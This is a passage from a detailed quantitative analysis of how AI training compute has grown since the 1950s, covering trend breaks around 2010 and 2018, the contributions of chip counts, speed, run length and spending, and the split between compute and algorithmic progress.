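This is good evidence that deep learning was under way before AlexNet, but weaker evidence about training compute, because a few laboratories can adopt a method years before it affects the size of a typical training run. It also doesn't establish 2010 as the date of the break, since the early work on graphics chips would fit 2006 and the consensus in speech recognition would fit 2011 or 2012.

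OpenAI put the break at 2012, but it may have chosen that date more because of how it built its dataset than because growth changed then. Its original series began with AlexNet in 2012, and it added the ten older results later in an addendum, so the dividing line between the two eras is also the one between the two batches of data. OpenAI's method would have put the break at 2012 even if growth had sped up a few years earlier.

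### Why OpenAI found 3.4 months

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and the 5.7 months of the 2022 study both describe the years after 2012. OpenAI fitted a single trend to 15 large systems, and its window closed with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. To find out what made the difference, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own larger sample over the same window and then over the years that followed. They did this for all models together and for the "regular-scale" and "large-scale" groups separately:

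| Window | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2), 31 models | 4.5 months (3.2 to 7.8), 24 models | 3.0 months (2.1 to 3.5), 7 models, from late 2015 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1), 62 models | 4.2 months (3.1 to 6.0), 47 models | 8.7 months (5.4 to 14.6), 15 models |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.8), 93 models | 5.7 months (5.0 to 6.8), 72 models | 10.7 months (7.8 to 27.2), 19 models, from late 2015 |

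The choice of window accounts for most of the disagreement. Fitting twice as many models over the same five years gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The interval for that fit runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both 3.4 and 5.7. Five years of data with this much scatter aren't enough to distinguish the two rates, and OpenAI used half as many systems and published no interval.

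In the table, compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first window and every 4.5 months in the second, but every 5.7 months over the two together. The combined trend is slower than either part because the fitted line drops between the windows. It ends the first at 1e21 FLOP in December 2017 and starts the second at 5e19, twenty times lower.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer to explain the results with two trends. On this view, companies began spending much more on a few flagship models in late 2015, and OpenAI's single line was too steep because it ran from ordinary models at the start of the window to flagship models at the end. This probably explains part of the difference. But the same pattern remains without the large models. Training compute for regular-scale models doubled every 4.5 and 4.2 months in the two windows but every 5.7 months overall, and their fitted line also drops in December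 2017, from 1e20 to 2e19 FLOP. A change in the mix of models, or noise, would explain the drop as well.

#### One model at the end of the line

The last points on a short trend line strongly affect its slope, and OpenAI's included AlphaGo Zero. The growth rate between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which came out 60.6 months later, depends on how AlphaGo Zero's compute is counted. If its compute includes the games it played against itself, it used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, which is 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. If its compute includes only the weight updates, as in Epoch AI's current figure, the ratio is about 1,400, which is 10.4 doublings, or one every 5.8 months.

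This is only an illustration, since two points are too few to estimate a trend, and the results fall so close to 3.4 and 5.7 months partly by luck. Still, the choice of counting method for a single model can move such an estimate from one published rate to the other.

Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) extended OpenAI's chart of training compute by three years and found that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

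Adding GPT-3, from May 2020, as a third point shows how far this stall depends on AlphaGo Zero. The calculation can also be done with GNMT, Google's translation system from 2016, as the middle point:

| Middle model | Compute | Doubling time from AlexNet to the middle model | Doubling time from the middle model to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, games included | 1.4e23 FLOP | 3.3 months | 27 months |
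| AlphaGo Zero, weight updates only | 6.5e20 FLOP | 5.8 months | 3.5 months |
| GNMT | 6.6e21 FLOP | 3.5 months | 7.9 months |

Measured directly from AlexNet to GPT-3, training compute doubled every 4.8 months. With AlphaGo Zero as a middle point, counting its self-play games makes growth very fast before it and almost flat after it. Counting only its weight updates makes growth appear to speed up, but that is misleading because AlphaGo Zero is then no longer near the top in compute. GNMT is the better middle point in that case, if its rather rough estimate can be trusted, and it suggests that growth at the top did slow down, though by much less than Lyzhov found.

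### The slowdown around 2018

A line with a kink always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. To decide whether the improvement is worth having, statisticians often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are if the fitted line is right. Lower scores are better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points. A kink adds two parameters, a second slope and a break date, so it lowers the overall score only if it improves the fit by more than about 12 points.

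Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, applied this test to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record-holder. The test favored the kinked line, with slower growth in its later part, by 32 points, and Lohn counts anything above 5 as strong evidence. Lohn warned that the trend for all models might be smoother. The selection rule is also a problem because, after one exceptionally large model, only other very large ones can qualify for years. An outlier therefore changes the sample as well as the line.

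Epoch AI made a broader comparison in 2024, with data from 2010 to May 2024. It compared a simple exponential with a kinked one, with one that could also jump at the break, and with hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. For the two shapes with a break, a program tried every date that left at least ten models on each side and kept the one with the best score. The table shows the difference in BIC from the simple exponential, so a negative number means that the more complicated shape did better:

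| Shape | Notable models | Frontier models | Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked exponential | +6.2 | −37.9 | −20.9 |
| Exponential with a jump | +9.5 | −44.2 | −19.2 |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | +36.7 | +39.1 |

For notable models, the simple exponential outperformed the kinked line, but not robustly, since the kinked line did better in 42% of the bootstrap samples. The best break date was December 2018, with an interval from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the period. The interval for growth after the break ran from 3.9 to over 100,000 times a year. Results like these are typical when a program has to report a break and the data don't contain a clear one. In some samples, the program puts the break near the end of the period, where a handful of models can produce almost any slope.

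For frontier models, by contrast, a trend with a break outperformed one without in every bootstrap sample. It also did better when Epoch AI defined the frontier as any number of the largest models from five to twenty, instead of ten. Epoch AI prefers to exclude the two AlphaGo models, which puts the break in January 2018 (interval October 2016 to August 2019) and growth after it at 4.2 times a year (3.6 to 4.9). Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3 times a year (2.8 to 4.1). Epoch AI's current table lists both at less than 1e21 FLOP, so they would no longer stand out in a new fit.

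Epoch AI did not report the frontier's growth rate before the kink, but it found that frontier compute grew 6.9 times a year from 2010 to June 2020. Growth therefore slowed from about seven times a year to a little over four, or from doubling about every four months to about every six. This slowdown is small compared with the change around 2010, and even the lowest of these rates is far above the 1.5 times a year of the decades before.

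### The rate since then

Epoch AI has refitted the trend several times as data came in, and the rates are not all for the same kind of model:

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 times (2.7 to 3.8) | 7.2 months |
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Notable | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7 times (4.3 to 5.2) | 5.4 months |
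| Frontier | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 times (5.9 to 8.0) | 4.3 months |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Frontier, without the two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Frontier language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5 times (4 to 6) | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI's current fit for notable models, which runs to September 2025, has an R² of 0.60. Its interval is somewhat too narrow because Epoch AI calculated it from the regression's standard error, and some models in the data share training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the top five frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

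Language models should be treated separately because they started far behind the largest systems in other fields. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024, as they caught up. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year around mid-2020, when they reached the overall frontier. Extrapolating from language models alone in 2020 would have overestimated the long-run growth rate.

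Epoch AI also checked its rates by extrapolating from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP, to two later models. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with an estimated 2e25. It gives 4e25 to 8e25 for December 2023, when Gemini Ultra came out with an estimated 5e25. The same calculation works for Grok 4, released in July 2025, after the analysis. It gives 3.7e26 to 1.2e27, and the estimate is 5e26, or growth of 4.2 times a year since GPT-3. The largest known runs have therefore kept to the slower rate that began around 2018.

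For notable models, by contrast, the estimate has risen each time the data were extended, from 3.2 to 4.1 to 4.7 times a year. Either accelerating growth or a gradual loss of small models from the sample would produce this pattern. The rule that counts any model costing over a million dollars as notable tends to shift the sample toward larger models. The 2022 study also does not fit the sequence, since its smaller sample had already given 4.4 times a year for 2010 to 2022.

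### A sharp kink or a gradual rise

The apparent break around 2010 could be a product of fitting two straight lines to the data. If growth had been speeding up steadily, lines fitted to the periods before and after 2010 would still have different slopes. Epoch AI raised this possibility in 2024 but left it for later work.

A rough calculation shows that the simplest smooth curves fit badly. In one such curve, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. To fit the data, it must be 0.17 orders of magnitude a year around 1981, the middle of the early period, and 0.64 around 2016, the middle of the later one. A straight line through those two points is negative before the late 1960s, so training compute would have shrunk for about the first fifteen years, but the early models show no such decline.

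Hyperbolic growth avoids this problem because its growth rate starts low and keeps rising. But a hyperbolic curve with the right average growth in both periods is growing 16 times a year by the start of 2022 and becomes infinite in 2027 or 2028. Actual growth in the early 2020s was 4 or 5 times a year. Hyperbolic growth also fit the frontier data far worse than a simple exponential did, and was the best fit in none of the bootstrap samples.

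Growth doesn't appear to have accelerated steadily within the fast period. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 (interval 3.9 to 8.5) and every 6.7 months from 2016 to 2022 (4.9 to 10.0). Growth may have slowed, but the intervals overlap widely.

A third possibility is that growth moved from one fairly steady rate to another over several years, perhaps between 2006 and 2013. We can't distinguish this from a sharp kink, because the 2022 sample has only seven models from 2010 and 2011, and a typical model is far enough from the trend line to hide a transition of that length. A gradual change is also more plausible, since laboratories adopted graphics chips at different times. The kinked exponential summarizes the two rates well, but it assumes that the change between them was sudden.

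### What a proper estimate of the date would take

A better method is to estimate the break year from the whole series since the 1950s and report the uncertainty in that estimate. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge experimental research, estimates a break from the data in another measure of AI progress, the compute multiplier. It tried every model release date that left at least three models on each side, fitting separate lines before and after each date. It then chose the date with the largest F-statistic, which measures how much better the two lines fit than a single one. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0). To calculate that interval, the study re-estimated the break date in every bootstrap sample, so the interval includes the uncertainty about the date, which the 2022 study of training compute does not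 carry over into its doubling times.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested its method on synthetic data before looking for a break in real capability scores. In the real scores it found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of its twofold threshold. Such a test is especially valuable when a program searches over many dates, because the best of them will look impressive even if there is no break. The largest F-statistic must exceed the largest one found in simulated data without a break.

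Nobody appears to have published such an estimate using training compute data going back to the 1950s. Epoch AI's 2024 search over break dates comes closest, but its data start in 2010, so it could find only later changes. A longer search could use the database described in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which covers over 3,700 models from 1950 to the present, though only about 60 notable models from before 2010 have a compute figure.

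We can estimate in advance how precisely a fit would date the break. The date is the point where the two trend lines cross, so its error is roughly the error in the gap between the lines divided by the difference in their slopes. In the 2022 data, early models typically lie about 1.5 orders of magnitude from their line. If 19 such models are spread evenly over the period, the standard error at the end of the line is about 2 × 1.5/√19, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The later line is about twice as precise where it begins, and the two errors combine to about 0.8. Dividing by the slope difference of 0.47 orders of magnitude per year gives a standard error of 1.7 years, or a 95% interval of about three years either way.

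That interval runs from about 2006 to 2012, around the crossing point in 2009. It includes both 2010 and 2012, so no method could have distinguished between them using the 2022 data. With today's 60 or so early models, the interval might shrink to about two years either way, which is still too wide to separate the two dates with confidence.

Even that is probably optimistic, because it covers only random scatter. A full test should also allow for errors of up to tenfold in the early compute estimates and treat models that share a training run as one observation. It should be run with and without Google's 2007 n-gram models, which fall near the end of the early line, where data points affect the estimated date most. Including them raises that end of the line and moves the crossing point later.

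## What made training compute grow faster than hardware improved

The chip-time formula covers every way a training run can grow: more chips, faster chips, higher utilisation or a longer run. Compute is the product of these four factors, so the logarithms of their growth rates add up to the logarithm of compute's growth rate. If one factor grows g times a year, its share of the growth in compute is log g divided by the log of compute's annual growth. Suppose a laboratory doubles its chips every year, and each year's chips are 1.41 times as fast as the last. Its compute grows 2.82 times a year, and the additional chips account for log 2 / log 2.82, or 67%, of that growth. The calculation is simpler with doubling times, because a factor's share is compute's doubling time divided by the factor's own.

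Chip counts and training time rise when somebody pays for more chip-hours. Speed per chip rises mostly because manufacturers make better chips. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so it can't drive growth for long.

### Better hardware, 1952 to 2010

Nobody appears to have collected the budgets of machine learning experiments from before 2010, so the evidence on early spending is indirect. Sevilla and colleagues' trend line for those years rises from 3e4 to 2e14 FLOP, a factor of about 7 billion. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have increased compute by a factor of about 540 million over the same 58 years. The remaining factor of about 12, or 4% a year, would have come from more machines, longer runs and better utilisation together. By the rule for doubling times, hardware accounts for 21.3/24, or 89%, of the growth. The interval for the early doubling time includes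 24 months, so the data are also consistent with hardware accounting for all of it.

The few hardware details available are consistent with this. Epoch AI has processor counts for seven models from 2005 to 2010. Five used a single processor, and the other two are Google's n-gram models of 2007. OpenAI thought that early growth was slow because researchers could make use of only a limited amount of compute and were unwilling to spend more.

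### More graphics chips, 2012 to 2017

According to OpenAI, most large-scale results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1 to 2 trillion operations a second, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days of compute. From 2014 to 2016, they used 10 to 100 chips, each with a peak speed of 5 to 10 trillion operations a second, for a total of 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days.

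The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale give a rough split. Between the two periods, compute rose 100-fold, the number of chips 11-fold and speed per chip fivefold. On that scale, more chips account for about half of the growth and faster chips for about a third. The remaining factor of 1.8 must have come from longer runs or better utilisation.

From 2014 to 2016, the method of dividing work among chips limited the size of training runs. In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the network and processes different examples, and the results are combined into one update of the weights. With more chips, each update draws on more examples, but beyond some point the additional examples hardly improve the update. In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways around this limit. They learned to train with very large batches and adopted methods that split naturally into separate jobs,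 such as training thousands of candidate networks or playing many games of Go at once. Google's TPUs, which are chips designed for neural networks, and faster connections between chips also helped. OpenAI attributed the growth partly to custom hardware, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

Switching to graphics chips made training much faster, but a laboratory could make the switch only once. AlexNet's cards were about eight times as fast as an ordinary processor, and OpenAI assumed about twice the utilisation for graphics chips, so the switch was worth a factor of about 16. After the break, training compute grew by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year more than before, so a factor of 16 would account for about two and a half years of the extra growth.

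### Chips, speed and time since 2018

For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor:

| Factor | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times (1.50 to 1.91) | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53 times (1.37 to 1.71) | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 times (1.36 to 1.48) | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 for compute, because different models lack different details and so each rate is based on a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which it knew for only 22 models. Utilisation seems to have grown about 1.1 times a year, which would account for 7% of the growth in compute.

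The split changes little if the data start in 2017 or 2019 instead of 2018, except that speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year from 2017, compared with 1.4 from 2018. If only the five largest models are counted instead of the ten largest, the share of growth due to using more chips rises to 48%.

A rate of 1.41 times a year is a doubling every two years, which is no faster than Moore's law in its loose form. Better chips supplied about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018, but they explain little or none of why it grew faster than in the decades before the break.

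The figure for training time, growth of 1.53 times a year, is the least settled. Epoch AI found growth of 1.4 times a year (1.3 to 1.5) in a sample of 38 large language models since 2020. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes only a fourfold increase in compute over ten years to longer runs, whereas growth of 1.53 times a year would give a 20-fold increase in seven years. One possible reason is that some runs before 2018 were already long, such as AlphaGo Zero's, which lasted 40 days.

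Training time also has a natural limit, because the chips and algorithms chosen at the start of a very long run go out of date before it ends. Suppose a run lasts L years and has to finish by a certain day. If technology improves at a continuous rate q, the run's effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−qL), which is greatest when L = 1/q. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold. Then q = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, give or take two years. If they then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of the current fivefold, unless developers bought more chips to compensate.

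### What the runs cost

Training compute is also the product of dollars spent and operations per dollar. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest when it came out.

The purchase price of the chips would exaggerate the cost of a run, because the owner can use them again afterwards. Cottier and colleagues therefore charged each run only for the value its chips lost while it lasted. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve per dollar, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 1.38 times, a year:

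hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

To this they added electricity. GPT-4 comes to $40 million by this method, though the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

Training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Costs estimated from cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The largest uncertainty is the price of TPUs, which Google doesn't sell. When models trained on TPUs are excluded, costs grew by a factor of 3.0 a year.

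Frontier compute grew about 4.2 times a year over roughly the same years, so spending, which grew 2.4 times a year, accounts for 61% of the growth (log 2.4 / log 4.2). Operations per dollar must have grown by the remaining factor of 1.75 a year. The factor of 1.38 above covers part of this, but it measures speed only on 32-bit numbers. Developers have since moved to shorter number formats, on which chips run faster. Epoch AI puts that gain at eightfold over ten years, or 1.23 times a year. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.70 a year.

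Splitting the growth into the number of chips, their speed and training time attributes a larger share to spending. More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they account for 73% of the growth since 2018. The two methods cover different models and years, so between 60% and 75% is a fair summary of spending's share.

### From AlexNet to GPT-4.5

The same method works for a single pair of models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a language model from February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 63,000 chips and 122 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9e14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI lists the model at 2.1e26 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of

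2.1 × 10²⁶ / (63,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 122 × 86,400) ≈ 0.32

| Factor | AlexNet (2012) | GPT-4.5 (2025) | Increase | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 63,000 | 32,000 times | 2.3 times | 52% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.58e12 | 9.9e14 | 630 times | 1.7 times | 32% |
| Utilisation | 31% | 32% | 1.0 times | 1.0 times | 0% |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 122 days | 22 times | 1.3 times | 16% |
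| Training compute | 4.7e17 FLOP | 2.1e26 FLOP | 450 million times | 5.0 times | 100% |

The utilisation is plausible, but it can't be used to check the other numbers, because Epoch AI probably calculated the FLOP figure from the same cluster size and duration. Even so, the shares are fairly insensitive to the cluster size. The share attributed to the number of chips falls to 50% with 40,000 chips instead of 63,000, and rises to 54% with 100,000.

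Speed per chip rose by a factor of 630 over this period, 8.5 times the factor of 74 that Moore's law would suggest, assuming a doubling every two years. Epoch AI attributes an eightfold gain to shorter number formats, which would account for nearly all of the difference.

Some of the speed also came from buying more expensive chips. AlexNet's GTX 580 was a gaming card that sold for about $500, and AI chips now cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If an H100 costs at least 40 times as much as a GTX 580, speed per dollar rose at most 16-fold. A gaming card is an unusually cheap starting point, so this comparison probably understates the improvement in hardware. Still, because higher spending bought some of the speed, the 52% and 16% for chips and time are a minimum for spending's share.

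The GPT-4.5 run cost around $390 million at the rental prices Epoch AI assumes, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Extending Cottier and colleagues' cost trend from GPT-4 gives about $440 million at rental prices, or $220 million by their preferred method. Costs seem to have stayed close to the trend after the data used to estimate it ended.

### Why growth was fastest before 2018

Chip counts grew fastest in the early years. AlexNet used two chips, and Epoch AI lists 10,000 for GPT-3 in 2020, so the count grew about threefold a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, which used 200,000, it grew 1.8-fold a year. Frontier compute growth therefore probably slowed around 2018 because chip counts were growing more slowly.

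Epoch AI has suggested that the years from 2010 to 2018 were a "compute overhang", a time when researchers could have used far more compute than they did. Experiments in 2010 were small relative to the hardware available. Once developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could catch up quickly using small but fast-growing clusters of graphics chips. Training runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed.

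Google's n-gram models give a rough idea of how large the overhang was. If the company could use 1,500 processors for one language model in 2007, it could presumably have used 1,500 of AlexNet's cards in 2012, for a run 750 times as large as AlexNet's. Frontier compute was growing about sevenfold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold, so the gap would have shrunk fivefold each year and closed around the end of 2016. That is a year before the best estimate for the slowdown, but within that estimate's interval. The calculation is crude, but it shows that catching up could plausibly have taken about as long as the fast period lasted.

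The threshold of 1e22 FLOP also makes some sense. A run of that size would have needed about 1,400 K80 graphics cards, a common type in 2016, running for a month. In Epoch AI's table, the largest run grew only from 6.6e21 FLOP in September 2016 to 2.2e22 in September 2019. (This uses a rough estimate for GNMT and leaves out AlphaGo Zero's games.) But eight months later GPT-3 used 3.1e23, 14 times as much. This looks more like a delay while companies built clusters than a lasting slowdown.

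Epoch AI is not confident in the overhang explanation and says it lacks the information to tell what caused the slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues, who saw slower growth among their "large-scale" models, had already listed several other candidates:

- **A chip shortage.** Chips were scarce from 2020 to 2022, and in 2021 graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the list price. This came too late to start a slowdown that Epoch AI dates to between October 2016 and August 2019.
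- **Engineering.** A very large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers have to divide its layers among many chips and keep data moving between them. This often takes a dedicated team. The timing fits, and the need for such clusters is already part of the overhang explanation.
- **Budgets.** Google's T5 project may have cost $10 million in cloud computing, and even a large company can't multiply such sums indefinitely. If operations per dollar grew 1.75 times a year before 2018 as well, spending on frontier runs was growing about fourfold a year, compared with 2.4-fold in the cost data since 2016.
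- **Secrecy.** Companies may not have published their largest models. This is a better explanation for the gaps in the data since 2023 than for a slowdown five years earlier.

The budget explanation is hard to distinguish from the overhang explanation, because an overhang ends when budgets begin to limit the size of training runs. The two differ mainly in what they imply about the early years. If there was an overhang, the sevenfold annual growth in those years was a one-time catch-up, and we shouldn't expect larger budgets alone to bring it back.

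Growth slowed less than some researchers expected, though the pressures they identified were real. Grok 4 in 2025 used about 250 times as much compute as the largest known training run of 2021. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had argued in 2022 that the growth could not last long because training was expensive and AI chips were in limited supply. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also cited diminishing returns and weak demand for the largest models.

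### Spending in 2026

Spending remains the main source of growth in training compute. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training costs had grown 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures for frontier language models. On a log scale, spending accounts for 76% of the combined growth. The leading AI supercomputers show a similar split. Epoch AI found that their performance doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months, so spending accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the growth in performance.

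Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that five of these companies would invest more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. That makes borrowing and other outside money more important, though Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) judged that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on growth.

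Most of this money goes to things other than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. GPT-4.5's final run would have been about 8% of that. Serving users cost another $1.8 billion. A company's spending can therefore grow faster or slower than its largest run.

The supply of chips may become a tighter limit. If longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4 a year to fivefold annual growth in training compute, the computing power behind the largest runs must grow about 3.6-fold a year. The record for a single data center has nearly kept up, doubling every seven months since August 2024 according to Epoch AI, or growing 3.3-fold a year. But the total computing power of new AI chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest runs can outgrow this supply only by using a rising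 share of it. They have some room to do so, since Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Public data don't yet show that the runs themselves have kept pace. As of mid-2026, the largest run Epoch AI had found was still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at 5e26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from there would give about 5e27 FLOP by December 2026. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could complete a run of that size in about four months at 32% utilisation.

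## Estimating what share of AI progress comes from compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, but better algorithms have no natural unit, so researchers express an improvement as a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same performance. An algorithm that needs half the FLOP is twice as efficient. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year, which is the amount of compute that the base year's methods would have needed to match its performance.

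Suppose a laboratory trained its best model with 10²⁰ FLOP in 2016 and 10²² in 2020, and the methods of 2020 need a quarter as much compute as those of 2016. The later run then has an effective compute of 4 × 10²² FLOP in 2016 terms. Compute grew 100-fold, efficiency fourfold and effective compute 400-fold, so on a log scale compute accounts for log 100 / log 400, or 77%, of the growth. If both grow steadily, the doubling times are enough:

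compute's share = T_A / (T_A + T_C)

Here T_A is the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency and T_C is the doubling time of training compute. We know that T_C is about six months, so most of the difficulty is in estimating T_A.

### How to turn performance into a share

One way to find T_A is to fix a level of performance and see how much compute researchers needed to reach it in successive years. The other is to fit a curve to many models at once, with the calendar year standing in for the quality of algorithms. A simple version is

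ln(error) = a − b × ln(compute) − c × year

The coefficient b measures how much adding compute lowers the error, and c measures how much a year of progress lowers it when compute stays the same. A year of progress therefore lowers the error as much as multiplying compute by e^(c/b).

Dividing up a gain in accuracy is harder than dividing up growth in effective compute, because the benefit of one factor can depend on the other. Suppose an old model answers 60% of questions correctly. More compute alone would raise this to 70%, a better algorithm alone to 65%, and both together to 85%. If we add compute first, it contributes 10 points and the algorithm 15. If we add the algorithm first, it contributes 5 points and compute 20. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is a factor's average contribution over all possible orders. For compute, that is 15 of the 25 points, or 60%.

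### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) held performance constant. They trained open-source versions of well-known image networks and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet, which included the right label in its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as much compute per pass.

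The result depends on some details of the training procedure. Many of the networks first reached AlexNet's level exactly when the standard schedule cut the size of the weight adjustments. Smoothing that schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold.

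By 2018, algorithmic efficiency had improved 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold growth in training compute, and estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million times since 2012. On a log scale, compute accounts for 80% of that growth. If we leave out AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, compute grew only about 1,400-fold and its share falls to 69%.

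Hernandez and Brown thought 25-fold was probably too low for AI as a whole. In machine translation, a new kind of network had matched one from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. Their method also measures progress only after someone has reached the chosen level of performance, so it leaves out the ideas that made that level possible.

The estimated share depends heavily on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks. Early networks might not reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost all progress looks algorithmic when measured at a high accuracy level.

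Erdil and Besiroglu avoided picking a single performance level by fitting a curve with separate terms for compute, the number of training images and the year. The fitted coefficients are 0.159 for a year of progress and 0.154 for one natural-log unit of compute. Their ratio is 1.03, so efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year, which means it doubles every eight months. The average estimate over resampled data is a doubling time of nine months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months.

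The Shapley shares depend on which models are compared, and compute became more important relative to algorithms in later years. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, algorithms contributed 65% of the gain in accuracy and compute 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger later network, algorithms contributed 42%, compute 44% and additional images 15%.

### Language models and the two-thirds figure

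Epoch AI's statement that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models came from scale goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. The measure of performance is the loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the word that actually comes next. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and t for years since the base year, their curve is

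loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from limited data. Both shrink over time even if N and D stay fixed. The efficiency with which models use parameters grows at a rate of α_year/α, and the efficiency with which they use data grows at β_year/β. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the sum of these two rates.

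More data counts as more compute in this scheme. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year. That would account for a little over half of the fivefold annual growth in the training compute of the largest models.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the curve and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. They describe compute's share of the total as "slightly under two-thirds", though on a log scale it is 58%.

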